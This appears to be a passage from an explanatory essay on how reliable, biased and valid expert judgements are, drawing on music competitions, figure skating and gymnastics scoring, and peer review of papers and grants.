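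Attempts to repeat Tsay's finding have had mixed results. In one experiment in *Sound judgment*, 69 people chose between a winner and a non-winner, and they beat chance only when they heard the performances without seeing them. Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, accept that the effect can be reproduced but doubt that it means much. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) tested 155 people with performances on the piano and the shamisen, a Japanese lute, and found that the relative influence of sight and sound depended on how much the performers differed in quality. FORRT's *The vision heuristic*, a catalogue of replications, lists a failed 2025 attempt to repeat Tsay's related study of ensembles.

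The original result also gives little reason to think that juries choose winners by their looks. The top three finalists of an elite competition probably play about equally well, and nobody could be expected to rank them from six seconds of sound, whereas a jury hears whole works.

### Scoring by elements

Sports federations have put unusual effort into controlling their judges. The studies below compare a judge with the rest of the panel, so they measure agreement rather than repeatability. But they do show what happens when an institution breaks a verdict into parts and keeps records on its judges.

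Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, explain how figure skating is scored. A technical panel identifies each jump, spin or step sequence and decides its difficulty, which sets the element's base value. A separate panel, usually of nine judges, grades how well the skater performed each element, from −5 to +5. The final grade for each element is the average after removing the highest and lowest grades. The judges also mark composition, presentation and skating skills out of ten, and these marks are averaged in the same way.

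Trimming limits the effect of a large exaggeration but can slightly magnify a small one. Suppose six judges honestly give a jump 3 and three give it 2. Dropping the highest and lowest scores leaves an average of 2.71. If one of the three wants to help the skater and gives 3 instead of 2, the trimmed average rises by 0.14, to 2.86. If he gives 5, it is still 2.86, because the 5 is dropped. Without trimming, the 3 would have raised the average by 0.11 and the 5 by 0.33. Liu and Shen calculate that trimming a nine-judge panel removes only a small part of a typical judge's bias.

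In gymnastics, execution judges deduct points for faults that a written Code of Points defines. In the artistic and rhythmic disciplines, the panel score is usually the average of the middle three marks out of five. Mercier and Heiniger (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, designed the statistics that the International Gymnastics Federation uses to monitor its judges. They take the median of all available marks for a routine as the control score, a stand-in for its true quality, and calculate

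$$\text{marking score} = \frac{\text{judge's mark} - \text{control score}}{\text{typical error for that apparatus and level of performance}}.$$

The system divides a judge's error by the typical error for a routine of that quality, because judges are much more accurate on the best routines. If the typical error is 0.3 points for a poor routine and 0.1 for an excellent one, a judge who is 0.3 points off gets a marking score of 1 for the first and 3 for the second. The system squares these scores, averages them over all the routines a judge has marked and takes the square root. A perfect judge would get 0, and an average one gets about 1.

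The federation can use these scores to send its best judges to the most important competitions. The system also flags any mark that differs from the control score by more than twice the judge's own usual error and by more than 0.1 points. This rule flags about 5% of marks and makes it harder for a precise judge to cheat unnoticed.

Mercier and Heiniger applied the method to 21 competitions between 2013 and 2016 and found large differences even among the most highly qualified judges. They also tested the federation's "reference judges", whom it hand-picked and gave extra power in case the ordinary panel was incompetent or biased. In every discipline that used them, the reference judges were either indistinguishable from ordinary judges or worse. Mercier and Heiniger recommended keeping them as additional panel members without the extra power.

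### Favouring compatriots

Skating judges give higher marks to skaters from their own country. Liu and Shen studied 620 judges and 23,254 performances over the ten seasons since the sport stopped keeping judges' marks anonymous. They compared each judge's marks with colleagues' marks for the same performance, allowing for how generous the judge generally was. On average, judges gave compatriots extra points equal to about 1.73% of the best score in that discipline and season. If the best score is 200, that adds about 3.5 points to one judge's score but less than half a point to the average of nine judges.

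The bias was largest where judges had the most discretion. In singles, it was greater for step and choreographic sequences than for jumps and spins, and it was about twice as large in ice dance as in men's or women's skating. It has declined from an average of 2.43% in the first two seasons to 1.44% since 2021/22. The declines coincided with suspensions of judges for national bias and stricter reviews of their marks, but also, in 2018, with changes to the scoring scale, so monitoring may not explain all of the improvement.

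A judge might favor compatriots because he honestly prefers the style of skating taught in his own country. To test this, Liu and Shen used competitions that drew the starting order at random. Judges marked compatriots 1.99% higher when they skated first and 1.29% higher when they skated last, with an average premium of 1.64%. If honest taste has the same effect whatever the order, it can account for no more than 1.29 percentage points of that average, so at least a fifth must come from something else. Liu and Shen suggest that judges inflate marks strategically, since a judge who marks late in the event knows better whether extra points will matter. But a judge who has seen few skaters may also rely more on what he already knows, and he knows his compatriots best, which would produce the same decline without any intent to cheat.

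Judges' treatment of rivals is harder to explain innocently. In the second half of a competition, judges took an average of 0.26% off the score of a close rival who skated after their compatriot, but only if the compatriot was still in contention. The deduction is small, but several judges on a panel may have a compatriot to protect, and their deductions add up.

In *Nationalism in winter sports judging and its lessons for organizational decision making*, Zitzewitz (2006) found signs of vote trading among skating judges, whereas ski jumping judges seemed to correct for each other's national bias. He attributed part of the difference to who chose the judges. In remarks quoted in Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014), he said that ski jumping's international federation selected the least biased judges for the Olympics, while national skating federations selected the most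 biased.

Newer data support this contrast less well. Liu and Shen found that the apparent favours to colleagues' compatriots halved, and were no longer significant for the total score, once they accounted better for the skaters' quality. In ski jumping, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski analysed 76,775 marks from 203 competitions between 2010 and 2017 and found that judges still favoured their compatriots, according to Science Norway. According to the study's abstract, published by the University of Tübingen, this bias was stronger among judges from more corrupt countries, and having a compatriot on the panel did not significantly change the marks a jumper received from the other judges.

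Liu and Shen simulated the figure skating results at the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan with other judging panels that the random draw could have produced. The winner changed in 45–57% of the simulations for ice dance and 20–27% for the women's event, depending on how they modelled honest disagreement. Even an unbiased panel could have chosen differently in a close contest, so these figures don't show that the winners owed their medals to cheating. Liu and Shen propose keeping judges from the leading skaters' federations off the panel where possible, as skating already does for the technical panel.

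### Why sports panels may do better than wine panels

Liu and Shen's figures imply that 95–98% of the variation in skating judges' total scores within each event type comes from differences between performances, compared with about a third for journal reviewers. The skating share is so high partly because every judge's total includes the same base values from the technical panel, and partly because the data mix junior skaters with world champions. Judges can hardly fail to agree that a champion is better than a beginner. Wine judges probably see a narrower range of quality, since wineries have little reason to enter their worst bottles.

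Splitting a performance into elements probably makes a judge's total score more repeatable. Suppose a judge's grade for a single element has a repeatability of 0.5. If all the elements reflect the same skill and the judge's errors on them are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a repeatability of 0.92 for the total of twelve elements. Errors can't cancel this way when a wine judge gives one overall score. But a preference for a particular skater affects all twelve grades in the same direction, so adding them up doesn't remove it.

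Written criteria are a less certain explanation, because some wine competitions have them too. *More Evidence that Tasting Expertise is Real* (Food and Wine Aesthetics, 2020) describes eight special tables that Christian Wolf, the organiser of the Mundus Vini competition, set up in 2019, including one of women, one of men and one of younger tasters. The tables' results matched closely on most wines. Wolf credited his modified version of the OIV scoring sheet. The wine critic Tim Atkin, who calls the OIV system a joke and refuses to judge at competitions that use it, credited the tasters. Averaging alone may explain the agreement, since tables at the competition have six or seven judges. If two single judges' scores correlate at only 0.3, the average scores of two tables of seven will correlate at 0.75.

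Gymnastics offers more evidence against the importance of precise rules. In the two disciplines where Mercier and Heiniger analysed marks for artistry as well as execution, they were surprised to find that judges' errors varied with the quality of the routine in almost the same way for both types of mark.

Feedback is a more promising explanation. Gymnastics judges can learn how far thousands of their marks were from the panel's, and their federation can stop choosing the worst judges. But the timing of feedback matters. Mercier and Heiniger cite an experiment in which judges who saw each other's marks during the event adjusted their own to match, which raises agreement without making anyone more accurate.

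Fatigue may matter most for wine, because a taster working through 30 glasses has to contend with alcohol and a tired palate, while a skating judge mainly has to stay alert. Organisers could easily test for fatigue by placing replicates close together in some flights and far apart in others, or by comparing short flights with long ones.

### Judges who are consistently wrong

A skating judge who always adds 2% for compatriots would pass any blind-replicate test, because he would add it both times. Comparing him with his colleagues exposes the bias only because they come from other countries and don't share it. If the other judges on a panel all make the same mistake, the comparison favours them over a judge who doesn't. Mercier and Heiniger acknowledge that a judge with a poor marking score may be accurate but "out of consensus with other inaccurate judges".

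Their remedy is to have technical committees review the routines on video and produce a better control score. This comes closer to ground truth than most institutions can get, though the committee members may be friends of the judges they are checking and may already know what marks those judges gave. Video is most useful for errors caused by where the judges sit. In an experiment that Mercier and Heiniger cite, judges of the still rings made systematic errors because of their viewing angle. If a whole panel sat on the same side of the hall, every judge could make the same error each time, and the panel's median score would include it.

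## Bias: prestige, novelty and conformity in reviewers' verdicts

If reviewers all rate a paper more highly because its author is famous, their scores share a bias. Averaging the scores reduces random error but not this bias.

Suppose two papers are equally good, but every reviewer gives one of them an extra point for its author's fame. Individual taste and the noise of the occasion again have variances of 1 and 0.5. If one reviewer reads each paper, the unknown author's paper gets the higher score 28% of the time. With twenty reviewers per paper, it gets the higher average about 0.5% of the time. Averaging more scores reduces the random variation that sometimes put the unknown author ahead, but it doesn't reduce the bias, because every reviewer shares it.

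### Changing the name on a paper

To measure prestige bias, a researcher has to change the author's name and leave the manuscript alone. The psychologists Peters and Ceci tried this with twelve published articles from prestigious American psychology departments. They invented new authors and institutions, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Three journals recognised the article. Eight of the other nine rejected it, often citing "serious methodological flaws".

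*A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* describes Peters and Ceci's study as famous but widely criticised. One weakness is that they did not resubmit any articles under the original names for comparison. The journals rejected about 80% of submissions, and at that rate at least eight of nine ordinary manuscripts would be rejected 44% of the time. These manuscripts had already passed review once, so they were probably better than average. NeurIPS committees rejected about half of the papers that another committee had accepted, and at that rate at least eight of nine would be rejected 2% of the time. The study therefore suggests that names mattered, but it can't separate their effect from ordinary inconsistency between reviewers.

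*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes a much larger experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly divided the reviewers into a single-blind group and a double-blind group. Reviewers in both groups were anonymous to the authors, but only the single-blind reviewers could see the authors' names. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

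Single-blind reviewers, who could see authors' names and affiliations, were more likely than double-blind reviewers to recommend papers by famous authors, with odds 1.63 times as high. The multiplier was 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies. If a double-blind reviewer had a 25% chance of recommending a paper, these estimates imply a 35% chance for a single-blind reviewer if the author was famous and 41% if the paper came from a top company. Single-blind reviewers also bid to review fewer papers and favoured those from top universities and companies.

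These multipliers may be too high. Tomkins and colleagues used the double-blind reviewers' average score to separate merit from favouritism, although those reviewers' scores correlated with each other at only 0.38. If top universities really do produce better papers, such a noisy measure picks up only part of the difference, and the analysis counts the rest as favouritism. In *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019), Stelmakh, Shah and Singh showed by simulation that a test designed to give a false positive 5% of the time could do so half the time or more. They did not claim there was no bias. By a rough linear calculation, measurement error could explain the whole effect only if double-blind reviewers had scored papers from top universities about 0.6 standard deviations above the rest, and papers from top companies about 0.9 above. Measurement error probably explains some of the effect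 but not all of it.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42 citations. They worked at the same institute, and neither had posted the paper online. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review it, and each was randomly assigned to see Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The table gives the recommendations of the 313 reviewers whose invitation named nobody, so the name could not have affected their decision to take part.

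| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Smith's name helped the paper more than Inoua's hurt it. Other reviewers saw a name in the invitation, as they would at most single-blind journals. About 39% of those who replied to an invitation with Smith's name agreed to review, compared with 29% for Inoua's. Reviewers who accepted an invitation with Inoua's name were also more lenient. When the name appeared in the invitation, Inoua's disadvantage relative to an anonymous paper was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained.

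### Weaker and null results

Few pairs of authors differ as much in prestige as Smith and Inoua, and experiments with smaller contrasts have found less bias. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate an abstract. Scientists in the same field read the same abstract, but the affiliation shown was a prestigious American university, a less prestigious one or a less prestigious university abroad. The differences in ratings were close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out an average effect larger than about 0.3 points in either direction on a scale with a range of 16 points. But the participants were rating abstracts in an online survey and had nothing at stake. The experiment also tested the effect of institutions, which may matter less to reviewers than the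 name of someone whose work they admire.

Studies of real review processes have found mixed evidence of bias toward prestigious institutions. The economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. According to Tomkins and colleagues, authors at top and bottom institutions did about as well under one system as the other, while those at mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers could see their names. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of 13,000 abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association, in which abstracts from prestigious American institutions did better when reviewers could see authors' names.

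Personal fame has had a more consistent effect. Okike and colleagues sent orthopaedic reviewers a fabricated manuscript under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Reviewers who saw the names were considerably more favourable than those who did not. Tomkins and colleagues estimated that having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable review by about 3.1.

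Two recent analyses measured the influence of prestige at an ordinary conference, ICLR, without inventing or removing any names. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers but lets authors post preprints, so a reviewer can often find out who wrote a paper. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of submissions: those with a public preprint before reviewing began, and those kept private until after the decisions. Authors at prestigious institutions got higher ratings in both groups, perhaps because they wrote better papers, but their advantage was larger where a preprint revealed the names.

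The extra advantage of the most prestigious institutions over the least prestigious was small, between 0.06 and 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, depending on how the researchers accounted for multiple authors. It wasn't significant when they considered only the first author. Reputation mattered most for papers with middling ratings and hardly at all for very good or very bad ones. Authors choose whether to post a preprint, so papers with and without one may differ in ways other than visibility.

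Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, found a similar pattern in area chairs' later decisions on 10,416 papers with borderline reviewer scores from 2019 to 2025. At the same reviewer scores, papers without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. The gap was 3.4 points where a preprint had revealed the authors and only 0.2 points where none had. Even the 3.4-point gap is much smaller than the one between Smith and Inoua, but *The present and future of peer review* warns that small biases can accumulate into large disparities.

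### Should a track record count?

Some researchers would not call all of this bias. They can argue that an author's track record is evidence about the quality of a new paper, and that reviewers should see authors' names because they should use all the evidence they have.

A track record is plausibly evidence of quality. In the ICLR data, better-known authors got higher ratings even when no preprint revealed who they were. Ibrahim and colleagues also looked at what happened to borderline papers after the decision. If area chairs were holding less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' papers should later have done better than other papers with the same scores and the same decision. Across 27 comparisons of citations, novelty and other outcomes, the researchers found no reliable sign of this. Area chairs may have used the names as a fairly accurate guide to quality. But fame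 also attracts citations, and although Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for this, citations remain an imperfect measure of quality.

A small calculation shows how much weight a name could deserve. Suppose that the quality of papers varies around each author's average with a variance of 1, and that one reviewer's reading adds an error with a variance of 2. Agreement between two reviewers of papers by similar authors is then one third, close to the average for journals. An established author's papers average one point above the field and an unknown author's papers are average. If reviewers' readings put a paper by each of them half a point above the field, the best estimate from $k$ independent readings still rates the established author's paper higher by

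$$\text{gap} = \frac{2}{k+2}.$$

With one reviewer, the gap is 0.67 points. A reviewer who ignored the record would discard good evidence, because a single reading is so unreliable.

The same formula shows how a name can count too much. The gap should shrink to 0.40 with three reviewers and 0.17 with ten, because the author's record adds less information when there are more reviews. But if each reviewer has already adjusted their score for the name, averaging the scores leaves the gap at 0.67 however many reviewers there are. An editor who then favors a well-known author widens the gap further. Readers may widen it again, because they see the author's name on the published paper and don't know that the reviewers have already taken it into account.

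An author's publication record may partly reflect earlier favour, since a paper accepted because of the author's name adds to the list that impresses the next reviewer. A newcomer has no such list and needs acceptances to build one. If reviewers reject a newcomer's good paper because most newcomers' papers are weaker, their rule may be accurate on average, but the journal never finds out which rejections were mistakes. A newcomer can do little about this except write a paper good enough to overcome reviewers' low expectations.

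Whether reviewers should use all the evidence also depends on what they are certifying. A funder has good reason to look at a team's past work, because it must judge whether the team can finish the project. A journal reviewer is certifying only the manuscript, and a proof with a gap is invalid however famous its author is. The sociologist Robert Merton's norm of universalism requires scientists to judge claims by the same impersonal criteria whoever makes them. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* cites this norm as a reason for hiding authors' names.

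The experiments cannot show whether names make verdicts more accurate, because nobody knows the correct verdict on Smith and Inoua's paper. They do suggest that reviewers use names carelessly. Smith's name raised the ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers could see the figures and tables, so they had little need to consider Smith's Nobel Prize when judging them. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good first impression raises ratings of unrelated qualities.

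A conference could keep some of the value of a track record by hiding authors' names until reviewers have submitted their scores and then showing the names to whoever makes the decision. The record would count only once, though newcomers would still be at a disadvantage. In 2017, WSDM revealed the names after reviewers had submitted their scores. Reviewers who had scored papers blind changed 41 scores afterwards, and those who had known the names from the start changed 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

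### What blinding costs

According to *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, the *American Sociological Review* was the first journal to require authors to put their names on a detachable cover page, and the practice spread from sociology to other social sciences and the humanities. The cover page takes almost no effort, but authors must also disguise references to their own earlier work, which may be impossible for a large, well-known software project.

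Editors also lose information under double-blind review. The American Economic Association announced in 2011 that it would end the practice, partly because reviewers found it harder to judge possible conflicts of interest without knowing who the authors were. At WSDM, 59 of 121 single-blind reviewers had a conflict of interest on record, compared with 47 of 121 double-blind reviewers. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a sample this small could have missed a real one.

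The association's other reason was that anonymity had become hard to maintain. Tomkins and colleagues cite a program that identified blinded papers' authors 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time when they had at least 100 earlier publications. Human reviewers often guess wrong, but *Prestige over merit* (2025) notes that they frequently recognise senior authors. Preprints make guessing unnecessary, and 37.8% of the ICLR 2026 papers that received a decision had one before reviewing began. Blinding is therefore least effective for the people whose names most influence reviewers. It still helps an unknown author whom a reviewer would otherwise have marked down, although a reviewer who doesn't recognise the work may guess that nobody famous wrote it.

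Optional anonymity doesn't solve this. IOP Publishing, a large physics publisher, encouraged but didn't require authors to hide their names. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 of its journals and found that more prestigious first authors were less likely to hide their names. If well-known authors keep their names on, reviewers can take a missing name as a hint that the author is obscure.

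### Novel proposals

Hiding names does not remove biases that arise from the content of the work. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned medical research proposals to evaluators, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own area of expertise.

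The evidence for the effect of expertise is stronger because proposals were randomly assigned to specialists or to reviewers from less closely related fields. Specialists may see more flaws, or they may be tougher on work that competes with theirs.

Novelty is part of the proposal itself, so researchers cannot assign it at random. Novel proposals may have received lower scores because evaluators dislike unfamiliar ideas, or because untried ideas fail more often and applicants have less preliminary evidence for them. Only the second explanation would justify the lower scores, and even then a funder might prefer a small chance of a major discovery to a near certainty of a minor one. Citation counts are a poor way to decide between these explanations. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that early citations also undervalue novel work, so they may reflect the same bias as the reviewers' scores.

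### Unwelcome results

Reviewers may also prefer results that confirm what they already believe. In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a sardonic comment on Peters and Ceci's study, Armstrong offered authors a formula for getting published that included not challenging existing beliefs and not obtaining surprising results. *Personal attributes of authors and reviewers* lists similar complaints that reviewers are biased against replications, negative results and studies that challenge conventional wisdom.

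An experimenter can test reviewers for bias by sending them manuscripts with identical methods and different results. Michael Mahoney did so in 1977, and his reviewers were harsher when the results contradicted their own theoretical views. In a 2010 trial at two orthopaedic journals, Emerson and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to recommend a fabricated paper if it reported a positive result. The reviewers also caught fewer of the errors planted in that version.

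Reviewers can defend a preference for results that fit accepted theory much as they can defend a preference for famous authors. A result that contradicts a well-supported theory is more likely to be wrong, so it deserves a closer look. But the theory's support then counts twice, first when reviewers judge the studies and again when readers weigh the published ones. Suppose that 60 of 100 equally sound studies support a theory and 40 contradict it, and that reviewers accept half of the first group and a quarter of the second. Readers see 30 studies in favour and 10 against, and conclude that 75% of the evidence supports the theory, rather than 60%. The next reviewers will have even more reason to distrust a study that contradicts it.

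Reviewers can also conform to one another, as gymnastics judges did when they saw each other's marks. Wang and colleagues warn that early judgments may anchor later ones and that negative comments may carry too much weight. The simplest protection is to collect every score before showing any, including on grant panels that discuss proposals as a group.

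## Validity: do favourable verdicts pick out better work?

Even unbiased peer reviewers could choose the wrong papers, because they may be unable to recognise good work. Researchers test whether reviewers can recognise it by using proxies, measurable things that should correlate with quality. They have counted the citations of papers and the output of funded projects, planted errors in manuscripts to see which reviewers noticed, and tried to replicate published findings.

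### Citations of accepted and rejected papers

Citations are easy to count and reflect the choices of many readers, but those choices depend on more than quality. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argue that scientists mostly cite papers that help them persuade their own readers, so striking results get more citations than equally relevant null results. Acceptance also brings citations, because a paper at a leading conference appears sooner and reaches more people. If accepted papers end up with more citations than rejected ones, this may be because reviewers chose better papers or only because acceptance brought those papers more readers.

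Cortes and Lawrence avoided this problem by analysing the accepted and rejected papers from NeurIPS 2014 separately. Seven years after the conference, they looked up the citations of 414 accepted papers and of the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate the results. The correlation between reviewers' average score and citations was 0.05 among accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among rejected papers. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

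Noise in the scores alone can't explain the result for accepted papers. About half of the variation in a single reviewer's score was subjective, but the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55, so their correlation with another measure could be as high as √0.55, or 0.74.

Other answers on the same review form predicted citations better. Among accepted papers, citations had a correlation of 0.16 with reviewers' answers about likely impact and 0.25 with their confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations.

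### How much range restriction explains

Nearly all the accepted papers had scored well, and this small variation in scores limits how strongly they can correlate with citations. Lindner and Nakamura give an example of this effect, called range restriction, from pilot selection, where a screening test correlated at 0.64 with success in training. Among the 13% of applicants with the best test scores, the correlation was only 0.18. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) suggests that range restriction probably explains the NeurIPS result too.

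A rough calculation supports this. If selection reduces the standard deviation of scores to a fraction $u$ of what it was, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r_u = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}.$$

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, the conference accepts the top quarter, and scores are equally informative at every level. Then $u$ is about 0.73 for rejected papers and 0.49 for accepted ones. The observed correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies a correlation of 0.29 across all submissions and 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed correlation among accepted papers is lower, at 0.05, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the gap could be due to chance. The 2014 data therefore don't show that reviewers were worse at ranking good papers than bad ones.

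Larger samples support the same conclusion. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) compared scores with citations per month for accepted papers that had at least one citation. The correlation was between 0.085 and 0.103 for NeurIPS in 2021 to 2023, with more than 2,000 papers each year, and 0.148 for 4,920 ICLR papers. With that many papers, the correlations are clearly above zero, but they are very small.

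Authors may be better than reviewers at predicting which of their papers will be cited. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked researchers to rank their own submissions to ICML 2023, another large machine learning conference. Comparing papers by the same person removes most of the effect of that person's fame. Among 280 authors with several accepted papers, the authors' favourites averaged 27.4 citations over 16 months and their least favourite papers averaged 13.8. When reviewers' final scores were used instead of the authors' rankings, the averages were 25.6 and 17.6, a difference that was not statistically significant.

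Much of that contrast comes from one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. It adds about 3.5 citations, or more if it was counted more than once, to both the average for authors' favourites and the average for low-scored papers. Without it, reviewers' scores would have separated the accepted papers about as well as authors' rankings did. Authors' rankings have a firmer advantage among rejected papers, where authors' favourites averaged 12.4 citations and their least favourites 6.4. The rejected papers that reviewers scored higher averaged 10.0, and those they scored lower averaged 9.2.

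Reviewers do no better at picking out disruptive papers, which are roughly those that redirect later research instead of extending earlier work. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), 8,586 accepted ICLR papers were on average as disruptive as 13,716 rejected ones. But a careful paper that extends earlier work may be excellent without being disruptive, so this measure may miss much of what reviewers look for.

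### Grant scores and later output

A grant panel's judgement is harder to test because comparing funded and refused applicants would partly measure the research that the money made possible. Most researchers therefore compare funded projects with each other.

*Does peer review choose the best science?*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of a 2015 paper by Li and Agha, describes how they followed 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Each application had a percentile score that ranked it among those the same committee reviewed that year, with 0 the best. Projects that scored one standard deviation worse (about ten points) produced papers with 19% fewer citations in total.

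A panel could achieve this without reading the proposals, by favouring people with strong records. Li and Agha therefore compared applicants with similar publications, earlier grants, experience and institutions, working in the same field and year. A score one standard deviation worse still went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the research. The reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

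Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the agency now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one grant had more citations than the median and another had fewer, the scores would rank the more cited grant first 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 334 produced no citations at all.

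Fang and colleagues dropped the quarter of grants with the worst scores, which should weaken the relationship but doesn't account for much of the disagreement. In Li and Agha's full sample, the average grant received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A difference of 19% is about 54 citations, so the correlation between scores and citations was roughly 54/574, or 0.09. Scores therefore explained about 1% of the variation there as well.

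The two papers mostly describe the same weak relationship in different ways. An agency that funds thousands of projects will get research that is cited noticeably more if it follows its panels' scores, because luck averages out across projects. But the scores are little help in predicting which of two applicants' projects will do better.

Fang and colleagues go further and claim that scores between 3 and 20 can't distinguish more productive grants from less productive ones, but their evidence for this is weaker. They found no significant difference between grants at neighbouring percentiles, such as 8 and 9. Across their whole sample, however, each extra point went with 9.6 fewer citations, and a comparison of neighbours would usually miss a difference of that size. With about 5,000 grants at each percentile and citations as variable as in the full sample, the difference between neighbours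 has a standard error of about 11. Li and Agha's curve, by contrast, falls steadily from the best scores to about the 50th percentile.

Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH office that manages peer review, object to all such tests. NIH institutes chose about 15% of new grants in 2007 and 2008 out of order, passing over applications with better scores. They also negotiated changes to budgets and plans, especially for projects with worse scores, so the finished research was not quite what the panel had judged. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (2018) replies that if panels can recognise promising research, funded projects with better scores should still receive more citations. Lindner and Nakamura say a proper test would fund projects at random from the entire range of applications. Few funders would want to spend public money on proposals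 their own experts considered hopeless.

### Planted errors

Experimenters can create ground truth for one part of a manuscript's quality by inserting known errors. As part of a trial of reviewer training at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*) sent 607 reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

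Several reviewers find more errors than one, but they often notice the same obvious ones. Three reviewers who each found 2.58 of the nine errors would together find about 5.7 if they worked independently and every error were equally easy to spot. Because some errors are easier to spot than others, the actual total is likely to be lower. The error that *BMJ* reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigned patients to treatments.

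Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

These experiments may make reviewers look worse than they are. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws has enough reason to reject a paper and may not bother to list the other seven. But a study cited in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* found that reviewers also identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real randomised trials.

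Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a *BMJ* test paper had spotted its biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Noticing the flaw probably led some of them to reject the paper, although reviewers who already disliked it may also have searched harder for faults. Many reviewers neither rejected the paper nor mentioned the flaw, which could invalidate the trial's result.

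### Replication as a test of review

Replication comes closer than citations to testing whether a published claim is true. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated studies from 164 papers that 54 journals had published between 2009 and 2018. They counted a replication as successful if it gave a statistically significant result in the original direction, and 49.3% of the papers met this standard. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

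The replication rate depends heavily on the criterion for success. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen criteria, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A failed replication doesn't always mean that the original paper was wrong, because the new study may have missed a real effect or differed from the original in an important way. It also doesn't always mean that the reviewers judged badly, because well-designed studies sometimes produce false results by chance, and a reviewer who sees only the manuscript can't know when this has happened.

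We also can't tell from these results how much review improved the literature, because nobody replicated the papers that the journals rejected. If only 30% of submissions would have replicated, reviewers and editors picked out the sounder ones fairly well, but if half would have, they did no better than chance on this measure. Journals may even lower replication rates by preferring positive findings. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of the claims were statistically significant. A journal that selects for significance will publish too many results exaggerated by chance, even if it receives plenty of sound studies with null results.

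### Rejecting weak work and ranking strong work

Li and Agha found that panels' scores were most informative among the very best grant applications. After allowing for the applicant's record, they found no clear relationship between a grant's score and how many little-cited papers it produced. These findings do not fit neatly with many scientists' belief that reviewers can weed out bad work but can't rank good work. Fang and colleagues, for instance, describe general agreement that panels can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. But Li and Agha's sample contained few applications that a panel had thought really weak, so they could not test how well panels reject those.

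Selectivity also makes rejections look more accurate than acceptances, just as it made the two NeurIPS committees seem to agree more about rejections than about acceptances. If a conference accepted a quarter of its submissions, and its scores correlated with citations at 0.29 (the rough estimate for NeurIPS), it would reject 86% of the papers that end up in the bottom quarter by citations but accept only 38% of those in the top quarter. Choosing at random would reject 75% of the first group and accept 25% of the second, so the reviewers improve on chance by about the same amount in both.

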